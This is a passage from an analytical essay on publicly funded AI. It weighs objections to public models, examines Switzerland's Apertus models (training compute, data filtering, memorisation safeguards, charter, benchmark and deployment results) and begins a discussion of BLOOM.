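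A model can be much weaker than that and still serve as a yardstick. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that officials with their own AI expertise can judge a contractor's product and price better than officials who outsource everything. Franklin Roosevelt made a similar case for public power stations in the 1930s. A model two years behind the frontier would be good enough, as long as its developers published what it cost to train and run. This part of the argument is stronger than the part about prices, and it would be much cheaper to act on.

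### Five objections and their replies

Tan and colleagues answer five objections to public AI. They are not neutral, since some of them belong to LAION or the Public AI Network, but they state the opposing views fairly.

The simplest objection to public AI is that the market is working, because companies already offer advanced models cheaply or for free. Tan and colleagues reply that people who can use a chatbot today have no say in how it works and no guarantee that they can use it tomorrow. One of their examples is GPT-SW3, which a Swedish team trained because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and other Scandinavian languages. The example also supports the objection, because commercial models have since become fluent in Swedish, although nobody in Sweden decided when or on what terms that happened.

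Other critics think open-source AI will catch up on its own, given time. Tan and colleagues respond with Hugging Face download figures, arguing that the most widely used open models come from rich companies, except for a few that had public support.

| Model | Developer | Monthly downloads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP, which matches sounds with text | LAION, with public supercomputers | 14 million |
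| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 6 million |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit | 900,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Ai2, a non-profit | 170,000 |

Meta's Llama had 35 times as many downloads as OLMo, a non-profit's model, and Tan and colleagues add that developers build Llama into other models far more often. This is reasonable evidence that volunteers and non-profits will not displace the companies soon.

Downloads are a poor measure of quality, though. Pythia dates from 2023 and is much weaker than OLMo 3, yet it had five times the downloads, probably because researchers had built it into their experiments. OLMo 3 had also been out for only about two months. CLAP had more than twice as many downloads as Llama, but few people would conclude that it is the more important model. As with LAION's totals, downloads also don't show how many people use a model, because a hosting company can download it once and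 serve a million people.

The comparison also provides little evidence about public ownership, because EleutherAI and Ai2 are both private organisations. CLAP's popularity suggests that public computing can support a widely used specialised tool, but these figures don't show whether it can support a popular general-purpose assistant.

A third objection is that private hosting is enough, since services such as Hugging Face and OpenRouter already make open models available at low prices. Tan and colleagues reply that this hosting could disappear or its terms could change. This is their weakest answer, because when several companies host the same downloadable model, users can switch if one closes or changes its terms. The greater risk is that the developer will not release the next model.

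Private hosting has not made open models as convenient as closed ones. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* concedes that closed systems are winning because they are easier to use. A developer can build a working prototype in minutes with a closed model, but has to gather the parts of an open system from several places. Some public projects now subsidise inference partly to make open models more convenient.

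Governments could also regulate AI instead of building it. Tan and colleagues argue that rules can curb harmful behaviour but do little to guarantee that people can use AI. The Public AI Network says regulation lets a society brake but not steer. Sitaraman and Pascal want governments to do both, and their proposed rules would address concentration in hardware more directly than a public model could. The rules would separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, much as American law once stopped railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, and would require chip makers and cloud providers to serve all customers on equal terms. This could help a university that needs to rent chips, whereas a free model would not. Smaller countries would struggle to impose such rules on foreign companies, so a joint public project may be more realistic for those countries.

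The remaining objection is that public projects waste money and fall under the influence of special interests. In response, Tan and colleagues cite GPS, the internet, CERN and the Hubble Space Telescope. Hubble is an odd choice because NASA launched it years late with a misshapen mirror, and astronauts had to correct the fault in orbit three years later. It then did superb science, and the delay mattered little because no competing telescope was overtaking it. An AI model that arrived three years late would be obsolete. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, complains that policy papers on AI often contain ideas six months out of date, a delay Lockwood considers negligible for a government but very long for the industry.

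Sitaraman and Pascal's better reply is that governments also waste money when they buy from companies. American defence contractors routinely deliver late and over budget, and the government keeps hiring them because it has few alternatives. The fair comparison for a public laboratory is therefore a government contract, not a private laboratory at its best. But a public laboratory would still need engineers who can work at the industry's speed. Sitaraman and Pascal expect staff who care about the mission to cost less than contractors, but current AI salaries make that hard to count on.

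### Free models from private companies

Open-weight models from private companies are a harder problem for public AI, because they already give users an alternative at no cost to taxpayers. By Raschka's measure, the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only about three months behind a leading closed model. Moonshot is Chinese, as are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Tan and colleagues admit that the models from OpenEuroLLM, Europe's largest public project of this kind, are so far unremarkable compared with Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, or with the open models from OpenAI and Nvidia. A government that wants a capable model outside the control of the American cloud companies can already download one, if it has the machines to run it.

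The objection that this only replaces dependence on America with dependence on China is partly right, but a downloaded model runs without its developer, so neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can switch it off. Users can also alter it. Sieker and colleagues mention that Perplexity, an American search company, published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had "un-censored". But Perplexity could correct only the behaviour it noticed, and it had no training data to search for the rest. A fully open public model would have an advantage here, even if it were less capable, because users could search its training data.

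The other reason to build a public model is in case companies stop giving theirs away. If every company stopped today, the best open model would be about three months behind the frontier and would fall another month behind each month. A public laboratory that stayed 18 months behind the frontier would have the best open model after 15 months, and one that stayed three years behind would have it after almost three years. A laboratory could do better by post-training the last free weights, if the licences allowed it.

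The claim that a public model would give users an alternative therefore holds only in a weaker form. Users already have alternatives, and a public model would mainly protect them against losing these. That protection requires a team that keeps training new models, even in years when nobody needs them. A single large project would not provide it, because its model would soon be out of date and its staff would leave for other jobs.

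### Public money and private profit

Anyone can use an open model, including the largest companies. Sieker and colleagues describe a strategy called commoditising the complement, in which a company keeps control of one product and encourages competition in the products that go with it. Nvidia and cloud companies benefit when models are free, because whoever runs them needs chips. Tan and colleagues say that Meta would gain if governments paid for inference on open models, since cheaper inference makes the applications that use it more valuable. Closed laboratories can also use the datasets, tests and training methods that open projects publish, without giving anything back.

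A newer example comes from programming, where volunteers who write open-source software increasingly use AI coding agents. The cheapest way to get the best agents is usually a subscription that works only in the provider's own program. The provider can then record the volunteers' instructions and corrections, which Tan and colleagues describe as highly valuable training data, and use them to improve a closed product, even though the volunteers meant their work to benefit everyone.

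Public projects also pay these companies directly. LAION's plan would have spent most of its money on chips. Sieker and colleagues give their highest rating for publicness to Alia, a language model from the publicly funded Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and describe systems at that level as free from commercial dependencies, yet the centre's AI chips come from Nvidia. They rate OLMo one level lower because Ai2 partnered with Google for the computers. They also accept in the white paper that even massive public investment in data centres would leave governments reliant on Nvidia.

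There is strong evidence that a few companies control hardware, and this control limits what a public model can achieve. It could weaken the companies that sell access to models but send more business to those that sell chips and cloud services.

This objection isn't decisive. GPS has made phone companies a lot of money and still serves everyone who needs directions. Private profit from a public good becomes a problem when it gives a company more power over the people who use that good. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, calls openness a tool rather than a cure. It recommends that governments enforce competition law and attach conditions to their funding, such as open licences and public governance. Those conditions would bind companies that take public money, but they would not stop a closed laboratory from training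 on an open dataset. A licence could forbid that, but then the dataset would no longer be open to all.

### The state as owner

Moving power from companies to governments also creates risks. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected personal data in bulk, so they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight of public AI. They expect political appointees, Congress and the press to hold its developers to account. But Congress and the press have the least access to classified facilities, where Sitaraman and Pascal would put the most dangerous systems.

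Some governments work so closely with companies that the distinction between public and private control loses much of its meaning. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and the policy analyst Karun Parek found four common approaches in case studies covering nine countries. Governments outsource AI to companies, collaborate in networks, merge state and corporate efforts, or build public options. The concentration argument assumes that a public body can give citizens an alternative to a private one, but citizens cannot turn to either for protection from the other where the state and its leading AI company act together.

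Military demand could push public AI further from its civilian aims. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares AI to the ships and weapons that the United States builds for itself, and suggests government-led development or open-weight models designed for defence. CERN's convention rules out military work, but none of the public AI proposals depends on a similar ban. If a government published the weights of a model designed for defence, any other army could download them.

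Open release gives citizens some protection against their own government. Mozilla wants neither large companies nor national governments to decide AI's future alone, and publishing a model's weights helps prevent that. A minister can order changes to the next version but cannot alter the copies people have already downloaded. Open release gives less protection to people who use the model on government computers, where officials could read their questions, and it does not stop a government from choosing biased training data. Auditors can help with both problems if they are independent of the body that runs the computers. Joint ownership by several countries can also help, because a government that wanted to tamper with the model would have to persuade or deceive its partners.

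## Apertus, Switzerland's publicly built open model

Apertus is a family of fully open language models that Swiss public institutions trained on a public supercomputer. The developers published how much computing they used, which data they excluded from training and how the models compared with those built by companies. Apertus is therefore some of the best available evidence on whether a public project can build a capable open model, and on what it gives up by following stricter rules than most companies.

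### Builders, funders and versions

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, lead the project together with CSCS, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, names CSCS and the ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, as the main funders. CSCS provided more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps, its supercomputer in Lugano, for both Apertus and research on more specialised models. Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state, also contributed.

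Taxpayers pay for most of Apertus, and public universities own it and make the decisions. Anyone, including companies, may use it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its owners cannot revoke that licence, as Meta can with Llama's. To get the weights for version 1.5, people must now accept an acceptable-use policy and share their email address and username, according to Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the model's page on Hugging Face. The team uses the email addresses to tell people about updates.

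Version 1.0 came out on 2 September 2025, the date on the press release EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS's *Apertus* (2025). It has 8 billion parameters in one size and 70 billion in the other. CSCS (2026) dates version 1.5 to 24 July 2026, and the official roadmap puts version 2.0 in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

Version 1.5 is the same pair of models with more training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained them to process images and sound as tokens, with one token for each block of 16 by 16 pixels and 40 for each second of audio. The models can now handle about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and can work through a problem in writing before they answer. The team has also released Apertus Mini, 16 compact models for people without large machines.

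### The training run

*Apertus*, the technical report on version 1.0 (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), explains how the models were built in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the work. Both models are dense and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. About 40% of that text was in languages other than English.

The training text covers 1,811 languages, which is the number in the web collection the team used. The team kept these languages in roughly the proportions found on the web, so many contribute very little text. Post-training covered 149 languages and the tests covered 94.

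The 6ND rule gives the computation for the larger model:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The team's more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. This is about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier, and below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. For version 1.5, the team trained the 70B model on another 2 trillion tokens, which adds about 13% to the compute and keeps the total below the threshold.

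A budget based on the formula alone would have been much too small. If the chips had run at half their peak speed, as the European Commission assumes in its guidelines, the job would have taken about 3.5 million GPU hours. The main run used around 6 million, excluding failures, downtime and the slow early weeks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU hours. The grant of 10 million hours was not generous, because it also had to cover the smaller model, the experiments and the project's other research.

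If its chips reached 40% of their peak performance, LAION's proposed facility of 100,000 chips could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, nearly 50 times the computation of the Apertus run. The Swiss chips averaged only about 20% over a realistic training time of 90 days. At that rate, LAION's facility could train about 24 models like Apertus 70B in 90 days. Even that capacity would change how a public laboratory works, because it would have enough computing time to recover from mistakes.

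Early training runs for Apertus were slow and erratic because of slow file storage and a bug in Nvidia's driver software, and a fault in the Linux operating system crashed some machines. Late in the run, the Swiss team tried a less precise number format that made training 26% faster. After about 300 billion tokens, the model's error rose sharply, so the team went back to an earlier copy of the model and the old format.

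Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the learning rate too low for the 70B model. The learning rate controls how much training changes the weights at each step. They had no time to test other values at that scale because the project's schedule was tight. A learning rate that was too low would help explain why the 70B model beats the 8B model by less than is usual in other model families. A well-funded company could have run more trials first or trained the model again.

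Before the main run, the team tested a new activation function (the step that each simple processing unit applies to its input) and a new method of updating the weights. Together with several smaller changes, these let a 3-billion-parameter model match a standard design while training on 30–40% fewer tokens. Once the technical faults were fixed, the long run was very stable. This shows that public researchers can train a model of Apertus's size on a public machine and improve on the published methods.

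Apertus shares the machine with other users, though. Alps has 10,752 of these chips, and the Apertus run used 38% of them at its peak. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people dispute how much public computing the project should get. Sharing caused a smaller problem when the team was gathering images for version 1.5 and its downloads looked suspicious to some websites. Xu and colleagues warn that repeated attempts could have led sites to block the whole supercomputer's internet address, disrupting unrelated science. A CERN for AI with its own building would avoid both problems, at a much higher price.

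Electricity was a minor expense. The chips used about 5 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days, which would cost $500,000 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Renting 10 million GPU hours commercially would have cost $20 million to $30 million, at a typical 2025 price of $2 to $3 an hour. That range roughly indicates the size of the public contribution, excluding salaries.

### Data rules and what they cost

The team aimed to comply with Swiss data protection and copyright law and with the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. It used only publicly available data and then removed much of it.

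Website owners can tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Dataset makers who respect the file usually check it only when they crawl, so if a newspaper began blocking AI crawlers in 2024, its 2019 articles would still be in the archives. The Swiss team collected the robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025 from the million English and million non-English domains that contribute the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers at that point, the team removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013.

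This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English ones, but probably made the model only slightly less capable. In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus, trained small models with and without data from the blocked sites. They found almost no loss of general knowledge without that data, but some loss in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where major publishers block crawlers.

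The rule is fairer to website owners than common practice, but it does not ensure consent. The team treated sites with no available robots.txt file as willing, and could not catch copies of blocked articles on other sites.

To protect personal data, the Apertus team used a program to replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in the training text with markers. This almost certainly did not reduce the model's performance. But it gives little protection, because it leaves in other personal details, such as someone's name, employer and illness. The team skipped this step for mathematics and code, where the program produced too many false positives.

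People can later ask the Swiss AI Initiative to delete their data, but open release makes these requests harder to carry out. A company with a closed model could start filtering its output the day it received a request, whereas the Initiative provides no output filter. Instead, it updates its data filters in response to requests, promises new weights at least twice a year, and advises users to download them every six months. Users who don't will keep the old model, along with whatever it learned about the person who made the request.

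**Memorisation.** A model that recites its training text can infringe copyright or expose private information. To discourage this, the team used a variant of the "goldfish" loss. Ordinary pretraining corrects the weights for the model's error on every token, but the goldfish version leaves out about one in fifty:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability that the model gave to the correct token xᵢ after reading the ones before it. Gᵢ is 0 for the tokens left out and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens for which Gᵢ is 1. A fixed formula applied to the 50 tokens before each token determines whether it is left out. A passage that appears a hundred times therefore has the same gaps every time, and the model is never trained to fill them. When it generates the passage, it has to predict the missing tokens without that training, and a wrong prediction tends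 to make the text that follows diverge from the original.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested whether Apertus reproduces its training text by planting passages from old books in the training data, between 1 and 128 times each. They then gave the finished model the start of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was about 0.18, the same as for passages that were not in the training data. The overlap was hardly any higher for passages planted 128 times than for those planted once.

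The method fails when slightly different copies of a text circulate. A different line break changes the formula's result, so a token skipped in one copy counts in another, and the model can learn the whole passage by combining them. Of 10,672 planted passages, the model reproduced 22 nearly word for word. All 22 were famous texts that are common on the web, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Those are out of copyright, but popular song lyrics and widely copied news stories circulate in the same way.

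The method skips about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, and the team reports minimal effect on the model's other abilities. Companies could adopt it now.

For post-training, the Apertus team used only example conversations whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use, and excluded "share-alike" material, such as text from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Of the rules the team tested, this one reduced performance the most. To measure the effect, the team trained an early version of the 8B model on a popular collection of examples, with and without the excluded items.

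The technical report puts the average loss at 5.8%, but that figure matches the result on just one test, which measures social bias. The average over all 13 tests in its table fell by about 7%, from 46.6% to 43.5%. The entire loss came from two versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while the average of the other 11 tests did not change. Scores fell from 53.8% to 39.1% on one version and from 51.3% to 25.3% on the stricter one. On six multilingual measures, the average loss was 4.3%.

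A drop that large on one exam, with none elsewhere, suggests that the filtered model had become less consistent at giving answers in the required form. That would be easier to fix than missing knowledge. Hernández-Cano and colleagues interpret the drop as a real trade-off between compliance and capability, which they accept.

Outsiders have checked some of this openness. The *Apertus* entry in the OSAI Index, which rates AI models for openness, lists the base model's training data as released and documented. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by a Dublin research group on AI accountability, scored the training data summary required by EU law at 87 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness, though it found the section on general information much less clear.

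Apertus still relied on companies despite its data rules. The team adapted its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from a Mistral model. In post-training it used answers generated by Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, and a reward model built on Llama to score answers. Version 1.5 used Qwen software to turn written conversations into speech. None of those companies publishes its full training data, so a researcher who traces an odd behavior in Apertus back through its data may reach another model and be unable to trace it further. The project also benefited from the free corporate models that public AI is supposed to replace if they disappear.

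### The charter

The Swiss team wrote and published a charter of 11 articles and trained Apertus to follow it on contested topics. The articles draw on Swiss political traditions such as neutrality, consensus and multilingualism. Article 10, for example, requires that humans stay in control and that the system show no interest in preserving itself or gaining power. Most companies decide privately how their models should behave, though some publish their principles.

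To apply the charter, the team first had a Qwen model sort about 450,000 prompts by whether they were controversial, and roughly one in six were classified that way. Several models generated answers to these prompts, and Qwen was given the charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. Post-training then made Apertus more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. The 8B model in version 1.5 also had a further stage of training on the charter. Since the charter affected only a minority of prompts, it probably did little harm to general ability.

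The main weakness is that the team used a Chinese company's model to judge how the published text, which describes what Swiss researchers wanted, applied to tens of thousands of answers on politics and morals. Much of Apertus's character therefore depends on how another model interprets general phrases. When the team tested several ways of having a model sort the prompts, the best agreed with human volunteers 73% of the time. The volunteers all agreed with one another on only 52% of the items, so a model could not be expected to settle every case.

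The team also asked 163 Swiss residents about the principles. Excluding neutral answers, agreement averaged 97.3%, and the least popular article, on the limits of professional advice, had 92.6%. This is weak evidence of democratic support. The sample was small and came from an online panel and a university laboratory. Few people would object to "preventing harm" or "respectful communication" in the abstract, and respondents did not have to choose between two principles in a hard case. The team plans to open the charter to wider revision. An international laboratory would have to do the same among countries that agree on less, and could not assume a shared tradition of neutrality or consensus.

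### Results on standard tests

The table compares the 70B version of Apertus 1.0 with two open-weight models of about the same size and with Ai2's fully open OLMo 2, which has fewer than half as many parameters. All scores are percentages from the Apertus team's own tests.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
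| MATH (competition problems) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| HumanEval (programming, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA (Swiss knowledge, five languages) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
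| HellaSwag (common sense, multilingual) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

Apertus scored lower than Llama and Qwen, two open-weight models released more than eight months earlier, on every test except the last. Its mathematics score was about half of theirs. On GPQA, where each question has four choices and random guessing would score about 25%, Apertus scored 30.6%. Llama and Qwen scored higher even on knowledge of Switzerland.

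The comparison with OLMo 2 is more awkward for the team, because that model is also fully open and much smaller, so openness cannot explain why it beat Apertus on four of the eight tests. Apertus won the programming test and the three multilingual tests. The multilingual wins are to be expected, since 40% of its training text was in languages other than English. Apertus is weak in mathematics and programming partly because version 1.0 had not gone through the extra post-training, used for most of its rivals, that rewards correct solutions.

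The 8B model did better against models of its own size. It scored 63.1% on SwitzerlandQA, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B at 60.0% and Qwen3 8B at 60.7%, although it scored 18.2% on MATH against Qwen's 66.8%. Apertus is also clearly better at Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has about 60,000 speakers. When translating one written form of Romansh into German, the 70B model scored 44.7 out of 100 for overlap with human translations, and Llama 3.3 scored 35.6. No large company has much reason to train for Romansh, so this is a public service, though a specialised model might provide it more cheaply.

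Apertus also shows social bias, despite its openness. The BBQ benchmark tests whether a model answers questions with stereotypes about, say, age or ethnicity, and a higher score means less bias. Apertus 70B scored 67.4%, below Llama's 72.0% and OLMo's 76.6%. It was also worse than every open-weight model in the comparison at recognising veiled insults against social groups. Swissinfo has also reported that Apertus shows bias despite its developers' transparency. Openness does let researchers look for the cause by searching the training text for the associations that the model has picked up.

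With version 1.5, the 8B Apertus model is now competitive in some respects, but the 70B model still is not. Xu and colleagues report that the new version improves on nearly every test. Written reasoning adds up to 20 points to the 8B model's mathematics scores, and the model follows instructions better than every rival they compared it with, including open-weight ones. Swissinfo reported that, by the team's own figures, the 70B model is well behind open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. There are also newer versions of those rivals than the ones in the team's comparison.

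Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, uses Apertus for its clients. Its head of language processing, Federico Magnolfi, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Scores on MMLU, a test of exam knowledge, suggest that the gap was, if anything, larger. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 86.4% for GPT-4. Apertus scored 69.6% in September 2025. The laboratories ran the test differently, so the comparison is rough, but Apertus was closer to GPT-3.5 than to GPT-4.

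### A test on questions about Zurich

Benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, runs ZüriCityGPT, a service that answers residents' questions from the city's official web pages. It finds relevant passages and passes them, with the question, to a language model that writes the answer. One version uses an OpenAI model and another uses Apertus. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares the two before and after both were upgraded that summer.

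| Measure | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, 20 test questions (1 to 6) | 4.40 | 4.70 | 4.90 | 5.15 |
| Good answers to real users | 40% | 59% | 70% | 87% |
| Faithfulness to the sources, real users (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Liip concludes that the quality gap between Apertus and OpenAI's model is closing and that their answers are now equivalent on most questions. The two models tied on 12 of the 20 test questions, OpenAI's model did better on six, and Apertus did better on two. In real use, the gap in the share of good answers shrank from 30 percentage points to 27.

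The 20 questions support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to. The gap in average score narrowed from 0.50 to 0.45, but only because of one question, which asked the model in German who it was. Luna scored 1 on it and Apertus 1.5 scored 6. That question hardly matters to someone looking for a waste dump, and without it the gap doubled from 0.37 to 0.74. The figures from real users are more reliable, though the new models had answered only a few hundred questions.

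Apertus 1.5 also refuses more often than version 1.0. It gave an acceptable answer to 17 of 20 questions, while version 1.0 did so for all 20. When a resident asked for the mayor's name, version 1.0 gave the previous mayor's name, and version 1.5 replied that the documents did not contain the answer. Most residents would prefer that reply to a wrong name.

Some of the difference comes from the software around the models. The Apertus version uses open-source search tools, which sometimes rank old statistics above new ones. It also receives half as much source text, because Liip wants to keep the bills similar and each token costs about four times as much with Apertus 70B, on a Swiss host, as with Luna, the smallest model in its family. A city that chose Apertus would pay more for somewhat worse answers, in return for control over its data and knowledge of how the model was made. Liip told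 Swissinfo that it had not yet used Apertus in projects for clients.

### Who uses it

Within weeks of Apertus's launch, some users called it "unusable" and complained that it failed basic questions. By its first anniversary, people had downloaded it more than four million times from Hugging Face. For comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had six million downloads in a single month.

Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred modified versions of Apertus. These counts are better evidence of use than downloads, since somebody had to decide to use the model. They are still modest, and they don't measure how many people each deployment serves. Companies and a non-profit service also host the model for the public.

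The canton of Ticino is the best example of a good fit. It is moving its automatic translation of official documents to Apertus, and its migration office benefits most. The office handles personal papers in many languages and cannot casually send them to an American company, so running Apertus on the canton's own systems lets it keep them in house. Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for translation between the national languages, and its head of deep learning, Damiano Binaghi, says this is "not charity". The canton could also run Qwen or Llama privately, so Apertus's good translation between the national languages and its documented origin explain the choice better than confidentiality does.

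EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, run Apertus in their newsroom to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Researchers at EPFL have used Apertus as one of the bases for MeditronFO, a fully open set of tools for building medical models.

The most telling use of Apertus is in Singapore, where the government-funded programme AI Singapore adapted it for one version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that they chose Apertus partly because it is fully open, since researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model was trained on. AI Singapore did not have to negotiate with Switzerland or pay it. Swiss public spending saved Singapore the cost of pretraining, which is how supporters of an international laboratory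 expect open models to work. Teo also said that truly open projects have to do without some data, which makes their models less capable. AI Singapore builds other versions of SEA-LION on other models.

### Staying behind the frontier on purpose

Apertus is meant to be a trustworthy and transparent base that others can build on. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Competing with them would have been unrealistic, since Apertus was trained with a third of the computation used for GPT-4.

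The statement leaves out the harder comparison, which is with the free weights from Alibaba, Meta or Moonshot. An organisation that wants a model on its own machines will usually choose between Apertus and these models, and rarely between Apertus and ChatGPT. The Swiss AI Initiative's home page, *Open weights, open data, open science*, goes further and calls Apertus competitive with top open models at both sizes. For the 70B model, the team's own results support that only on a few multilingual tests.

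How much the gap matters depends on what a public model is for. Officials can already use Apertus to gauge what it takes to train a language model, because they can look up the GPU hours, energy use and failures involved in training it. No leading company discloses as much. Researchers can also study the model itself, which is why AI Singapore and the medical researchers wanted it.

Apertus does not yet restrain prices. According to Liip's figures, it costs four times as much as OpenAI's Luna for lower quality, so OpenAI could quadruple Luna's price before a city like Zurich saved money by switching. Smaller versions of Apertus would cost less to run, and Liip would like one between the two current sizes.

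Apertus offers partial insurance against companies ending their release of model weights. If companies stopped today, a public team that stayed two years behind the frontier would need 21 months to have the best open model, and users would spend most of that time on ageing corporate models. Even so, an existing team with working code and a version planned for next year would be much more useful in that situation than a plan to hire one.

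A CERN for AI built on the Swiss plan would inherit these strengths and weaknesses. Unlike the Swiss project, it would also have to justify involving other countries. Switzerland has nine million people, and it trained Apertus without a treaty, on part of a machine it already owned. An international project would need a larger goal than a transparent model for research, translation and government offices to justify years of negotiation, because a medium-sized country can build such a model alone and give it to everybody else.

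More chips would help a public model like Apertus get closer to the frontier by allowing trial runs, a second attempt when the learning rate is wrong, and a much larger model. But chips do not explain why OLMo 2 did better than Apertus in mathematics with fewer than half as many parameters, or why Apertus 1.5 improved so much with little extra pretraining (about 13% more tokens for the large model and 27% for the small one). Much of that came from post-training, which needs skilled people more than chips, but LAION's plan would have put nearly all its money into hardware. The Swiss experience suggests that a laboratory with 100,000 chips and a university-sized post-training team would produce a larger Apertus, still some way behind the companies' models. To do better, it would have to keep good engineers for years, at salaries that public institutions do not usually pay.

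## BLOOM, OpenEuroLLM and the choice between shared and national models

Switzerland trained Apertus alone, but other public projects have been collaborations between countries. In 2022, volunteers from 38 countries built BLOOM on a French supercomputer, and it performed about as well as the original GPT-3. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European organisations, published its first official model in December 2026. Several governments have also supported models in their own languages, sometimes by providing time on the same few public supercomputers, so supporters of public AI disagree about how much of this work countries should pool.

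### BLOOM and its volunteers

BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, began in 2021 with a grant of computing time worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The company Hugging Face and a group of French language researchers led the project and soon opened it to anyone who wanted to help. More than 1,200 people registered. They formed 30 working groups, on subjects from model design to law and ethics, and hundreds of participants contributed to work the project published.

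The volunteers chose BLOOM's languages by starting with widely spoken ones, then letting any three fluent speakers add another if they promised to find text in it and help process it. The final list of 46 languages included about 20 from sub-Saharan Africa, such as Yoruba and Wolof. It included only four of the EU's 24 official languages, and German and Italian were among those left out.

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never released. The team trained it on 366 billion tokens, using 384 A100 chips for about three and a half months. By the 6ND rule, that is

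6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP,

or about a quarter more than GPT-3. In the BigScience paper on BLOOM, the team cites a Stanford comparison in which the model's accuracy in English was roughly level with the original GPT-3. It was behind the newer GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and also behind OPT, a model of the same size from Meta. English made up only about 30% of BLOOM's training text, so this was a respectable result, although GPT-3 was by then two years old.

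The team was also unlucky with its timing. Less than three weeks after the training run began, DeepMind published its Chinchilla research, which found that a fixed amount of computation produces the best model when the model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. BLOOM was trained on about two. By DeepMind's rule, the best use of the same computation would have been to train a model with 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, three times as much text as the volunteers had. That smaller model would probably have been better, and it would certainly have been easier to use. BLOOM's weights fill about 350 gigabytes, so hardly anyone who downloaded the full model could run it.

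BLOOM was soon outdated: in February 2023, seven months after BLOOM's release, Meta's researchers reported that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests. BigScience had published BLOOMZ, a version that follows instructions, but it never trained a successor to BLOOM, because it was a workshop with a planned end and had no permanent staff. Some participants went on to BigCode, which built open models for programming. Three people named on the BLOOM paper, including its first author, Teven Le Scao, were among the 18 people credited with Mistral's first model in 2023. France benefited because some of Mistral's early staff had learned to train large models on computing time it had paid for, but nobody was left to build the next BLOOM.

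Tan and colleagues credit BigScience, along with LAION and EleutherAI, with setting off a wave of open-source work. BigScience's volunteers helped choose languages, find text and design tests for BLOOM, but the training run depended on just over half a dozen full-time Hugging Face employees, with help from the supercomputer's staff and from engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia. A public laboratory that copied BigScience's openness without employing people like these would probably not finish a model.

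### OpenEuroLLM's members, money and computing time

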